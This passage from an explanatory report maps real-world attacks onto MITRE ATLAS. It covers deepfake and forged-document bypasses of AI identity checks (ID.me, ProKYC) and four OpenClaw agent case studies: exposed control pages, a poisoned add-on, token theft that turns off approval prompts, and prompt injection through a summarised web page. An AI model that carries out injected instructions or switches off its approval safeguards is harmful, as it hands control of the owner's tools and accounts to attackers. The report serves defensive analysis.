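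The fraud against ID.me, a company that checks identities online, shows that an attacker can pass an AI check even when the face matching works. From October 2020 to December 2021, a man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California. He obtained fake driving licences that combined stolen identities with photos of himself in wigs, then took selfies in the same wigs. The system correctly matched the selfies to the licence photos, since both showed the same man, but failed by accepting the forged licences. He received at least $3.4 million and later went to prison.

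The remaining two cases involve deepfake video. In one, researchers running an exercise put a victim's face over their own in a live video and passed a financial app's identity check. In the other, someone paid for ProKYC, a tool that produces both a fake identity document and a matching video selfie. In all four cases the attacker ends up with a verified account in a false name. Valid Accounts, by contrast, covers the use of credentials for existing accounts.

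MITRE links seven mitigations to this technique:

| Mitigation | Where it could fail in these cases |
|---|---|
| Hardening the model against altered inputs | The forged licences at ID.me carried real, unaltered photos of the fraudster |
| Using several different models | A convincing video may fool all of them |
| Using several kinds of sensor, such as depth cameras | An attacker who controls the phone may be able to fake their signals too |
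| Cleaning up inputs before the model sees them | A cleaned-up deepfake still shows the wrong face |
| Detecting adversarial inputs | A smooth, realistic video may not look like an attack |
| Detecting deepfakes | The man in wigs used his own face |
| Red-teaming | The testers may examine the model and overlook the camera |

The Shanghai fraud and both deepfake cases relied on replacing the camera's feed. Checking that the video came from a camera would address that weakness directly, but none of the seven descriptions mentions it.

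### OpenClaw: one product, several ways in

Attackers can usually get into a real product in more than one way. OpenClaw, formerly ClawdBot, is an open-source AI agent that can use messaging apps and run commands for its owner. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how MITRE mapped attacks on OpenClaw to ATLAS and looked for "chokepoint techniques" that attackers rely on. The July ATLAS file has four case studies involving OpenClaw, all based on researchers' work.

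| Case study | How the attack reached the victim | Technique | Tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| AML.CS0048 | Through control pages exposed to the internet | Exploit Public-Facing Application | Initial Access |
| AML.CS0049 | Through a poisoned add-on in a public directory | AI Supply Chain Compromise | Initial Access |
| AML.CS0050 | Through a link that the victim clicked | User Execution | Execution |
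| AML.CS0051 | Through a web page that the agent summarised | Drive-by Compromise | Initial Access |

In AML.CS0048, a researcher used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to find hundreds of exposed control pages. A configuration mistake let the researcher into some that required a login. The researcher found readable keys inside for Anthropic's models and for messaging services, so an attacker who got into an exposed page could then use other valid accounts.

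Case study AML.CS0049 describes an add-on running in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, but the add-on came from ClawdHub, a directory for a different agent. A weakness in one product's directory can therefore affect users of another.

AML.CS0050 has no Initial Access step, although the attack begins outside the victim's machine and ends with the researcher's commands running on it. Code on the linked website stole the token that controls the agent and then used it. MITRE tags the theft as Credential Access and the use as Privilege Escalation. OpenClaw's own threat model follows ATLAS's tactics but lists token theft under Initial Access. Its other two Initial Access threats are intercepting pairing codes and "AllowFrom spoofing", which means posing as a sender the agent is set to accept. All three concern who may control the agent, whereas the poisoned add-on and the malicious web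 page work through an authorized owner.

The attackers get in by different routes, but in every case except AML.CS0050, the agent then receives malicious instructions and carries them out with its own tools. Requiring the owner's approval for risky commands could therefore limit the damage from several kinds of entry, and MITRE links that measure to the misuse of agent tools. But approval can fail. In AML.CS0049, Claude Code asked before running the command, and the user agreed because the web address looked genuine. In AML.CS0050, the malicious code used the stolen token to turn off the approval requests.
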